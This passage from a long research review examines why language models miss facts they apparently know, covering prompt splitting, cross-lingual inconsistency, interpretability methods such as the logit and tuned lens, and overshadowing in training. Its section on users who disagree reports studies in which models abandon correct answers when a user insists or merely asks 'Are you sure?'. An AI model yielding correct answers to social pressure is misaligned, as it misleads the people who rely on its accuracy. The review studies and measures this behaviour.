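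All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. For 22 to 27 percent of the facts, depending on the model, one answer was correct and the other was wrong. Some of this disagreement comes from grading errors. The automatic judge agreed with a human on 92.0 percent of short answers and 94.8 percent of long ones. If its errors were independent, they alone would make about 12 percent of the answer pairs appear to disagree. Random grading errors would not consistently favour short answers, though, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

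In the combined prompts, accuracy fell from 51 percent on the first question to 30 percent on the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the load of handling several requests at once. But the fifth question may also have been harder, since a language model wrote the five questions from an article and could have started with the most prominent fact. Checking whether accuracy also fell from the first question to the fifth when each was asked alone would separate the two explanations.

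The models also did better after a run of correct answers and worse after a run of errors. After three errors in a row, accuracy fell from 45 to 24 percent. Half of the topics came from heavily viewed pages and half from obscure ones, so these runs may partly reflect how familiar each topic was.

Longer answers can also contain more errors because the model runs out of facts it knows well. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5 percent at about 500 words. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so the extra errors probably come mostly from ignorance or uncertain knowledge.

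Asking for the same five facts separately and in one combined prompt avoids that problem. The combined prompt contains no competing answers, and the model is still asked for the truth, so if it answers a question correctly only when asked separately, the most likely explanation is a failure of recall. The model's own earlier answers could still interfere.

### A user who disagrees

Models sometimes give up a correct answer when a user objects, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. Each model first answered a question without pressure. A scripted user then insisted on a particular wrong answer for three turns.

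The models ended up endorsing the user's answer in only 1.3 percent of conversations about simple facts in science, civics and medicine, but in 29.7 percent of those about logic puzzles in which they had to combine several clues to refute it. Yang and colleagues checked how often each model solved the same puzzle before the user objected, to find out whether the models were abandoning answers they could reach. The models endorsed the user's answer in 3.5 percent of conversations about puzzles they solved reliably and 35.5 percent of those about puzzles they could not solve. Most of the errors on the puzzles were therefore closer to errors of ignorance than to known-fact hallucinations.

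Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, found a much higher rate of yielding on factual questions. They gave GPT-5.4 mini multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged its answers without suggesting an alternative. The model abandoned 21 percent of its correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 23 percent on a multilingual version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

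Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. GPT-5.4 mini got about 80 percent of the MMLU questions right, and each had four options. If it knew some answers and guessed blindly on the rest, about 8 percent of its correct answers would have been lucky guesses, which is too few to explain a rate of 23 percent. The facts were also harder than those in the other study. In addition, Pokharel and Agrawal counted any change of answer, while Yang and colleagues counted only cases where the model endorsed the user's answer.

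The wording of the challenge mattered too. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 39 to 48 percent of its correct answers after messages such as "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." The other three kinds of challenge, such as an appeal to what most people think, changed only 13 to 18 percent. A flat statement that an answer is wrong resembles feedback from someone who has the answer key, and on a multiple-choice test the sensible response is to pick another option. The challenge therefore changes the task, because the model must now decide how far to trust the user.

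Even a question that adds no information can change a model's answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, compared with 15 to 34 percent when the user made a false counterclaim. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrongly yielded in 18 percent of trials. The rate for "Are you sure?" is a useful baseline because it indicates how many answers might change without any real argument.

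### The same fact in another language

Asking a question in another language is a better test of recall, because a faithful translation doesn't suggest a wrong answer or change the task. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models had probably learned in only one language. They took Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them and translated each question into the other 11. One such fact is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

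On questions that each model had answered correctly in the original language, GPT-4o gave the correct answer across languages 67 percent of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61 percent. Four small open models did so 17 to 40 percent of the time. Facts transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered every question correctly when the facts moved from German to Indonesian, but only 23.5 percent of them when the facts moved from Portuguese to Japanese.

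Hints helped Gemini 2.0 Flash answer some of the questions it had missed. It scored 62.3 percent without help, 70.0 percent when Goldman and colleagues told it which language to draw on, and 75.8 percent when they gave it the title of the article in that language. The name of a language reveals little about most answers, so the improvement suggests that the model knew some facts it failed to recall from the translated question alone. A title could reveal more, but it may also help by restoring a name to the spelling the model had learned.

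More recent studies have found the same kind of inconsistency in newer models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models answer more everyday trivia questions correctly, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably between languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found unstable answers in four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, even after converting every answer into English. Without that conversion, grading can mark a correct answer wrong because of the language it is in. In *PolyFact* (2026), models sometimes gave the right answer in English instead of the language of the question.

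Similar average scores can hide these inconsistencies. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on engineering questions in Persian and English. It found no detectable overall difference between the languages, yet for up to a fifth of the questions, the answer was right in one language and wrong in the other. The models answered each version only once, so some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the question in the same language. Many engineering questions require calculation as well as stored facts.

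Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested whether a model's errors in a second language come from unstable answers or from facts it can't reach in that language. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave 1992 as the year Kreeda Bharti was established, but in other languages it often gave a wrong year. When it was sampled repeatedly at the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. At a temperature of zero, it always answered 1986. A researcher who tested only at zero would have seen a consistent error and might have concluded that the model didn't have the fact in that language.

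For a broader test, the team collected ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Combining more responses would make the disagreement between languages clearer if the second language led a model to a different answer, but would reduce it if the responses were only more scattered. The gap shrank as the team added responses, and for about 90 percent of the *ECLeKTic* questions the combined answers became indistinguishable by the team's measure.

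That figure covers all the questions, including those on which the languages agreed from the start, so it doesn't mean that 90 percent of the errors were due to scatter. A model with only a rough idea of when an organisation was founded could also produce guesses centred near the right year. Still, the shrinking gap is good evidence that changing the language often makes a correct answer less likely without making it impossible.

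## What happens inside the model when it misses a known fact?

When a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, its weights are the same both times, so the difference must arise while it processes the prompt. Researchers can record an open model's hidden states in both runs and look for where they diverge. To interpret what they find, they need to know what happens in a successful run.

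### How recall normally works

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and included only those the model completed correctly.

Researchers have found that recall usually takes three steps. The model first builds up information about the subject in the hidden state at the last token of its name. In GPT-2, for example, the hidden state for "Iron Man" came to encode related words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Next, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Attention modules in the later layers then use the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the subject's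 hidden state and copy it to that last position.

To measure the first step, the team took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the end of the subject's name and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Before the first layer, even the most informative token of a name averaged 19 percent in GPT-2 and 29 percent in GPT-J. The MLP modules in the early layers added most of the information.

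To study the other two steps, the team stopped the last token from reading certain parts of the prompt for a few layers at a time. When they blocked the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, so the team thinks the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do.

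The copying step appeared in about 70 percent of the predictions. Other research also suggests that the path is a typical order of events, not a series of steps tied to particular layers. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about sound recordings, deleting its layers one at a time as it processed a clip about the Kennedy assassination. No single deletion stopped the answer from forming, although deleting the last layer garbled the output. The study examined only one clip in this detail.

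Geva and colleagues' account suggests where a model could fail to retrieve a fact it has stored, although they did not study wrong answers. The model might gather too little information about the subject, process the relation incorrectly, or fail to copy the attribute. Another word might also become more probable than the answer in the last layers.

### Reading the answer at each layer

In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed taking the last step of a model's computation, which turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities, and applying it to earlier layers as well. This method, called the logit lens, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at a given layer. Let $x^l$ be the hidden state above the last prompt token after layer $l$, let $\mathrm{LN}$ be the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns a hidden state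 into a score for each token. The logit lens computes

$$p^{\,l}_{\text{logit}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^l)\big)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

This works only if the middle layers represent words in the same way as the last one, and often they don't. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's hidden state into the format of the last layer, using a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ trained for that layer:

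$$p^{\,l}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l x^l + b_l)\big)$$

The tuned lens can detect a word before the logit lens does. But it is trained to predict the model's final output, so where a layer holds little information, it can produce whatever usually follows such a prompt. A word that it finds in the first few layers may therefore be a generic guess.

### One fact, two prompts

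Jiang and colleagues applied both lenses to their pairs of prompts about the same fact, one of which Llama2-7B-chat had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. In the successful runs, the probability of the correct token rose steeply around layer 20 of 32 and stayed high. In the failing run about Isaac Barrow, the correct token, "mathematics", had a low probability at every layer.

The wrong outputs, by contrast, were often visible under the tuned lens well before layer 20, and in Barrow's case from the first layer. Under the logit lens they appeared only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the wrong output is an early guess that persists to the end, and that the model never retrieves the fact. Barrow's case has a simpler explanation, since the tuned lens could predict "not" after "It is" without any information about Barrow.

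The team also measured how often each token ranked first, or among the top five, under the logit lens.

| Token | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, successful prompt | 78% | 93% |
| Correct answer, failing prompt | 31% | 57% |
| Wrong output, failing prompt | 68% | 93% |

To calculate these percentages, the team took each relation, such as a country's capital, and found the layer before the output at which the token most often reached that rank. They then averaged these peak frequencies over all the relations. The share of failures in which the correct answer surfaced at some point is probably higher than 31 percent, because the answer can surface at different layers in different cases.

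The contrast with 78 percent also results partly from how successful runs are defined. A run counts as successful if the correct token ranks first at the last layer, and a token that ranks first there often already did so a few layers earlier. But even at the peak layer, the correct token did not rank first in 22 percent of successful runs, so a low rank under the logit lens is weak evidence that the answer is missing.

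In some failing runs, the correct token was about as probable around layer 20 as in the successful run, but later layers suppressed it. Jiang and colleagues consider this less common than a failure to retrieve the answer.

To see which modules were involved, the researchers measured how far each one pushed the hidden state towards each token. In successful runs, the attention and MLP modules both pushed towards the correct answer, especially around layer 20. In failing runs, the last MLP modules pushed away from the correct answer and towards the wrong one. The researchers also zeroed module outputs at different positions in over 200 pairs of runs. Zeroing them at the subject's position affected the failing runs less than the successful ones, which suggests that the model used the subject less when it failed.

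Jiang and colleagues infer that the model processes the query incorrectly, retrieves too little about the fact, and then promotes a wrong token in its late MLP modules. The role of the MLP modules is the least certain part, because the last ones before the output may simply strengthen whichever token already scores highest, amplifying an earlier error.

### Moving hidden states between runs

Researchers can test what causes a miss by copying hidden states from a successful run into a failing one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, a separate study from the paper by Sok and colleagues with the same main title. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The formats differed only in layout (one might begin with "Question:" and another with "Q:") and in whether they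 included an instruction line, so the two prompts were much more alike than the matched queries about Barrow. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs for each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

They copied the hidden state at the last prompt token, about three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the same place in the failing run. The first token of the correct answer then became the top prediction in 56 to 89 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. When the hidden state came from a successful run on a different question, this happened in at most 12 percent.

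By that depth, a successful run has often already computed its answer, so the transplant comes close to inserting the answer directly. It still tests the remaining layers, which seldom overrode a correct answer once it was there. Late suppression is therefore unlikely to cause most failures, which supports the view of Jiang and colleagues that too little of the fact was retrieved earlier.

Copying only the outputs of the late MLP modules worked in 50 to 90 percent of pairs, compared with 24 to 64 percent for the late attention modules. But those MLP modules were processing a hidden state that already favoured the correct answer, so this doesn't show that the late MLP modules caused the failure. Copying only the module outputs from the middle layers also worked in 39 to 74 percent of pairs.

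Ruscio and Thompson also examined how often the correct answer is detectable partway through a failing run. They compared the correct answer's first token with the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. They counted the correct token as readable if its highest score in the middle layers was higher than that of every alternative.

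| Method of reading the middle layers | Failures in which the correct token was readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 27–31% |
| All three methods | 10–16% |
| Control probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

A random choice among nine tokens would pick the correct one 11 percent of the time, so the first three methods detected something, but the methods often disagreed about which failures were readable. A correct answer can also outscore the alternatives because it is more plausible, even if the model hasn't stored the fact. For someone with an Italian name, "Rome" would probably outscore "Tokyo" as a birthplace. These failures include every question the models got wrong, and the models answered only 14 to 28 percent correctly, so many of the errors were probably due to ignorance.

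Small technical mistakes can distort such readings. In an earlier version of the paper, Ruscio and Thompson applied the final rescaling twice, so the reconstructed predictions for one model matched its real first choice only 16 percent of the time. They corrected the error and withdrew their claim that models fall into two types with different causes of failure.

### When an answer can begin in several ways

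The lenses follow a single token, but many answers can begin with different tokens. Yeom and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the correct answer. For a question $Q$ and an answer $c$, let $S_c$ be the set of first tokens of every accepted name for the answer, including versions with different capitalisation or spacing. The probability mass on the answer is

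$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q)$$

$S_c$ typically contains 12 to 20 tokens. An error is a commitment failure if this mass is at least 0.2 for the correct answer.

In the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, the openings "Saint", "St" and "C" have a combined probability of 0.490. The paper reports a total of 0.501 for the correct answer, presumably because it includes less likely spellings. The correct answer is therefore more probable than "Moscow" (0.501 to 0.312), but greedy decoding still starts with "Mos". The calculation assumes that all of the probability on "Saint" and "C" belongs to the cathedral, although many other names begin the same way.

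The team tested nine instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models and their base versions on 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In the instruction-tuned models, between 16 and 47 percent of errors were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table also gives the share of errors that met a stricter standard, in which the model's first token could not begin any accepted answer.

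| Model | Correct answers (tuned) | Commitment failures among errors (tuned) | Strict cases among errors (tuned) | Commitment failures among errors (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 15% | 16% | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3B | 31% | 28% | 8% | 27% |
| Llama 8B | 33% | 33% | 9% | 27% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 47% | 10% | 40% |
| Qwen 0.8B | 8% | 16% | 3% | 15% |
| Qwen 2B | 11% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen 4B | 25% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
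| Qwen 9B | 29% | 32% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 36% | 41% | 6% | 42% |

The larger models made fewer errors overall but had more commitment failures. Among the instruction-tuned Llama models, the number of these failures rose from 401 at 1 billion parameters to 780 at 70 billion, or from 13 to 26 percent of all questions. Changing the cut-off from 0.2 affects the level but not the trend. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share was 54 percent with a cut-off of 0.1 and 37 percent with a cut-off of 0.4.

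Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning, which they say makes models commit more sharply to one answer. But the largest base models had similar rates, at 40 and 42 percent. The very low rates for three of the smaller Qwen base models mean little, because these models tend to start with a line break instead of an answer.

Instruction tuning had a clearer effect on how strongly a model favoured its wrong answer. In the strict cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models and from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models. In the Llama base models, and in the smallest and largest Qwen base models, it stayed between 0.26 and 0.33. Tuning seems to have made the models more confident in these errors without making the errors more common. The largest Llama had 210 strict cases before tuning and 170 after, and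 the largest Qwen had 119 before and 114 after.

### How much a correct first token proves

In roughly 80 percent of the commitment failures, the model produced a correct first token and then completed a wrong answer, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith." These cases are weak evidence of knowledge, because the first token may already have been part of the wrong name.

Ruscio and Thompson adjusted the last hidden state in failing runs until the correct first token had as much support as in a typical successful run. The model then produced that token in 83 to 93 percent of cases but gave the full correct answer in only 31 to 38 percent, so a correct first token usually wasn't enough to produce the rest of the name.

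Some of the 80 percent may not be errors. In the largest tuned models, about four in five of these answers matched an accepted name in their first two tokens. For Llama 70B, that is nearly a third of everything the study counted as an error. Yeom and colleagues explain such cases with examples like "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington, or "New York Times" when it is New York. However, they graded answers by substring matching, which normally means searching the output for an accepted name, and such a search would have marked both examples correct. The real cases could include correct answers that the model shortened or wrote in an unlisted form, and reading a sample by hand would show how many.

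The strict cases, which make up 3 to 10 percent of errors in the tuned models, avoid most of these problems. If the correct answer's first tokens have a combined probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten random samples starts with one of them is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. Many strict cases would therefore also count as semantic illusions in a test that samples repeatedly, as long as the model went on to complete the answer. But if a question has only a few plausible answers, a model could assign a probability of 0.2 to the correct one by guessing.

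The strict cases also rarely resemble the Saint Basil's example. In the largest tuned models, a single token typically held at least 99 percent of the correct answer's probability, so hardly any of it was split between spellings. The wrong token typically had about one and a half times as much probability as all the correct tokens together. Adding up the spellings before choosing an answer would have fixed only about 2 percent of the strict cases in these models, and 6 to 7 percent in their base versions.

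The paper's own figures weaken one of its main claims, that correct and incorrect answers differ in how the probability is spread and not in whether the model represents the answer. The paper describes the strict cases and the correct answers as matched, but they share only a minimum total probability of 0.2 on correct tokens. For the tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, that total averaged about 0.26 in the strict cases and 0.79 in the correct answers. The most probable correct token alone averaged 0.26 and 0.78. The main difference was that the model gave the correct answer much less probability when it failed.

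The evidence on longer answers is harder to use because the main text and the appendix support opposite conclusions about whether the model had the correct answer available. The main text reports an average mass of 0.77 on the correct answer at the decisive step in 500 full-sentence responses, even when the response was wrong. The appendix says wrong responses to a similar prompt had almost no mass on the correct answer at any step.

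### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Models also carry signals about whether a name is familiar, which are more directly relevant to errors of ignorance. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports finding such signals with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to determine what activates it.

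The team tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, across all four categories. The known-name feature responded to "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-name feature responded to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and to "20 Angry Men". The features that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers. The team found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

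They then used steering to test whether these features affect behaviour. Adding the unknown-name feature to the hidden states of the smaller Gemma chat model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the steered model made up an answer when asked when Wilson Brown was born, a question the unsteered model declined. The added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden states, so these experiments show what the features can do when strongly amplified, not how often they cause errors in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

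The features also affect the recall path. Some of the attention modules that copy attributes to the last token attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for known names.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing research described a related circuit in Claude that is active by default and leads to "I don't know." Features for known names switch it off. The researchers suggested that hallucinations often occur when those features do so by mistake.

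A model can recognize a name without having learned the particular fact it is asked for. Its training data may include a lot about a singer but nothing about where she was born. If recognizing the name is enough to suppress "I don't know", the model will guess. A wrong guess is then an error of ignorance, even though the subject is familiar.

The opposite mistake could produce a known-fact hallucination. If a misspelling or an unusual context made a known name look unfamiliar, the model would pay less attention to it and might retrieve too little, as Jiang and colleagues think happened in their failing runs. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", so a small change in spelling can activate it. They didn't test whether activating the feature this way causes wrong answers about facts the model gets right under the usual spelling.

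### Wrong answers that take the normal path

Some wrong answers depend on the subject of the question as strongly as correct answers do. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call these errors associated hallucinations. Their example is a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the model links them strongly. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer has no strong link to the subject, as when a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland.

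They sorted errors into these groups by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its predictions changed. They labelled an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This standard is demanding, since many correct answers must also fall below that average.

Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16 percent of all hallucinations for Llama and 14 percent for Mistral 7B. They were concentrated among famous subjects. For subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14 percent of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 34 percent were unassociated. For subjects with the fewest views, 1 percent were associated and 94 percent were unassociated.

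Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. When the team corrupted the hidden states above the subject's name or above the last token, both kinds of answer changed a lot, while unassociated errors changed much less. The subject's hidden state was about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5 percent weaker in the middle layers for unassociated errors.

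The hidden states at the last token showed a similar split. The team measured how alike they were within each group, using a score where 1 means two vectors point the same way. By layer 25, the score was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because each hidden state had picked up information about its own subject. For unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, probably because the hidden states mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared.

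Some of this similarity comes from how the team chose the groups. They picked associated errors for their dependence on attention to the subject, so it is no surprise that corrupting the subject's hidden state also disrupted them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results but treat the corruption tests as independent evidence. Those tests are not fully independent, because attention carries the subject's hidden state to the last token. The similarity scores are more convincing because the team didn't use them to sort the errors.

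Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. Jiang and colleagues found clear differences between correct and incorrect runs, possibly because they studied different errors. Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depended heavily on the subject. Nearly half of the incorrect outputs that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, and a reply such as "not clear" has no attribute to copy from the subject. If only a minority of the errors in Jiang and colleagues' matched queries depended heavily on the subject, those errors would have had little effect on the averages.

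The teams also used different measurements. Jiang and colleagues tracked the probability of particular tokens from layer to layer, while Cheang and colleagues measured which parts of the prompt influenced the output. A model could copy "Chicago" from Obama's hidden state by the same route it would use for "Honolulu", so the route would look normal even though the correct token never became the most probable.

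*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* offers some support for this. The study examined 73 clips that the model answered correctly from the sound, and looked at where in the model a wrong answer took hold if it received a text caption instead. This typically happened at about the depth where correct answers first emerge, not in the last layers. Some of these errors may have come from missing input, though, because a caption can leave out information that the recording contains.

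An associated error is not necessarily a known-fact hallucination. Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the model could give the correct answer in another test. A model that links Obama to Chicago might also know that he was born in Honolulu, or it might have learned only the link to Chicago. The table gives a possible example of each combination.

| | Correct under another test | Never correct |
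|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answer depends on the subject** | The model says Obama was born in Chicago, but answers "Honolulu" to a reworded question | The model says a singer was born in the city where she made her career, and never learned her birthplace |
| **Wrong answer barely depends on the subject** | The model says Isaac Barrow's field is "not clear", but completes another sentence with "mathematics" | The model says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland because it is a common answer |

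Barrow's placement is a guess, because Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much that reply depended on his name. Famous subjects probably supply many of the cases in the top left, since models store more facts about them and more misleading links. To find out how many, researchers could reword the questions behind the 1,406 associated errors and count how often the model then answers correctly.

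## Why does training leave models with facts they fail to use?

One explanation for why training leaves models with facts they fail to use is that learned associations compete. For example, a model may correctly link Obama to Chicago, where he lived for years. This link leads the model to name Chicago as his birthplace only if it is stronger than the link to his actual birthplace. Researchers have also found that further training can interfere with facts learned earlier, and that a model may recall a fact only in forms close to the one it learned. A better-known explanation is that developers reward models for guessing, but this mainly applies to facts the models never learned.

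### Common associations that crowd out rarer ones

When asked for a "famous singer in North Korea", a language model answered "Kim Jong Un". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate knowledge overshadowing, in which one part of a question has such strong associations that the model neglects another part. Here "North Korea" overshadows "singer". The term dates from *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

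To measure the effect, the team trained models from scratch on two groups of artificial statements, one common and one rare. The groups shared most of their tokens but differed in a short cue that determined the ending. In the team's example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If the New Year statements are much more common, the model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

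The overshadowing rate $R$ is the probability of the common ending after the rare cue, divided by its probability after its own cue. The team related $R$ to three variables:

- $P$, relative popularity, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- $L$, relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the rare cue. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words and "singer" is one of them, so $L = 7$.
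- $S$ is the size of the model.

When the team varied one of these and held the others constant, $R$ rose in proportion to its logarithm:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the common group's lead therefore adds the same amount to the rate, and overshadowing increases with model size. The team used the law to predict error rates in models trained further on natural-language tasks, and the predictions were off by 8.0 percent on average. The law can hold only over a limited range, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so the rise must eventually level off.

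The rate $R$ does not separate known-fact hallucinations from errors of ignorance, because it checks only that the model learned the common statements, not the rare ones. A model that had never learned "Groundhog Day" might also write "Year". The singer example has the same weakness, because the model may not know of any North Korean singer.

A decoding method the team designed provides better evidence. It compares the model's predictions with those it makes when the neglected word is masked, and favours answers that depend on that word. On the team's artificial questions, this raised the share that Llama-2-7B answered correctly from 20.8 to 46.8 percent without further training. The model could therefore already produce the rarer answer for at least a quarter of the questions.

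### The two-path model

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition mathematically, treating answering as a choice between paths. On each path, the model picks out a feature of the prompt (the key), then retrieves what training has taught it to do with that feature (the task).

For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking. This answer follows the shortcut path from "50 metres", which training text usually connects with going on foot. The correct path starts from "car wash", because the car has to be there to be washed.

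For a prompt $z$, the probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted sum over all combinations of a key $k$ and a task $t$:

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\, P(y \mid z; k,t)$$

Call the correct answer $y^*$ and the shortcut's wrong answer $y_s$. Let $f^*$ and $f_s$ be how frequent the correct path and the shortcut were in the training data, and let $q^*$ and $q_s$ be the probability that each path gives its own answer. The main theorem, in which $\gtrsim$ means "at least roughly", is

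$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{f_s\, q_s}{f^*\, q^*} \gtrsim 1$$

If the shortcut was more common in training than the correct path and predicts its answer at least as strongly, the model will favour the wrong answer, even when the prompt contains a detail that rules it out.

That conclusion follows largely from Hu and colleagues' assumption that once a prompt has brought up two candidates, nothing else in it affects which one the model favors. A model that doesn't use the detail that should decide between them will fall back on what was common in training, so the question is when models fail to use it. Hu and colleagues expect this to happen when the two candidates rarely appeared together in training, because the model then had little chance to learn how context distinguishes them.

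They also prove a version with a weaker assumption, that the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by at most $B$. The shortcut still outweighs the correct path if it was more than $B^2$ times as common. For instance, if a detail could triple the weight of the correct path and cut the shortcut's to a third, the shortcut would need to be more than nine times as common.

### Choosing between two similar scientists

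To test the idea, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called TrapQA. Its larger part has 2,925 questions, each asking the model to choose between two named scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. For each question, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists and added a fact that rules out one of them. One description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten, except for the added fact that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which rules out Einstein.

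In separate conversations, the team asked a yes/no question about the decisive fact for each scientist, such as "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" They also ran a version of the main test with both profiles in the prompt. They tested four models, each at two levels of thinking, without web search.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Names-only errors with both fact questions right |
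|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Claude with low thinking chose the wrong scientist 699 times, and in 424 of those cases it had answered both fact questions correctly. Missing knowledge still mattered, since Claude was wrong on 19 percent of the pairs where it got both fact questions right and 40 percent of the rest. Gemini's low error rates are harder to interpret because Gemini also wrote the questions.

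A model can answer a yes/no question correctly by guessing. If Claude often knew one of the two facts and guessed at random on the other, it would get both right about as often as it got exactly one right. It got exactly one right in 266 of its errors, so guessing could explain more than half of the 424 errors in which it got both right.

That estimate is probably too high, because Claude's guesses were not random. When it got exactly one fact question right, it had usually answered "no" to both. A model that says "no" whenever it is unsure can answer both questions correctly only if it knows the fact whose answer is "yes", and that fact is enough to identify the right scientist.

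### Failed recall or failed reasoning?

A wrong choice could mean that Claude did not recall Einstein's prize while reading the description, or that it recalled the prize and still failed to rule him out. The results with profiles favour the first explanation. When the facts were in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so comparing two scientists with a description is easy for these models. The hard part seems to be recalling the right fact when the question doesn't ask for it directly.

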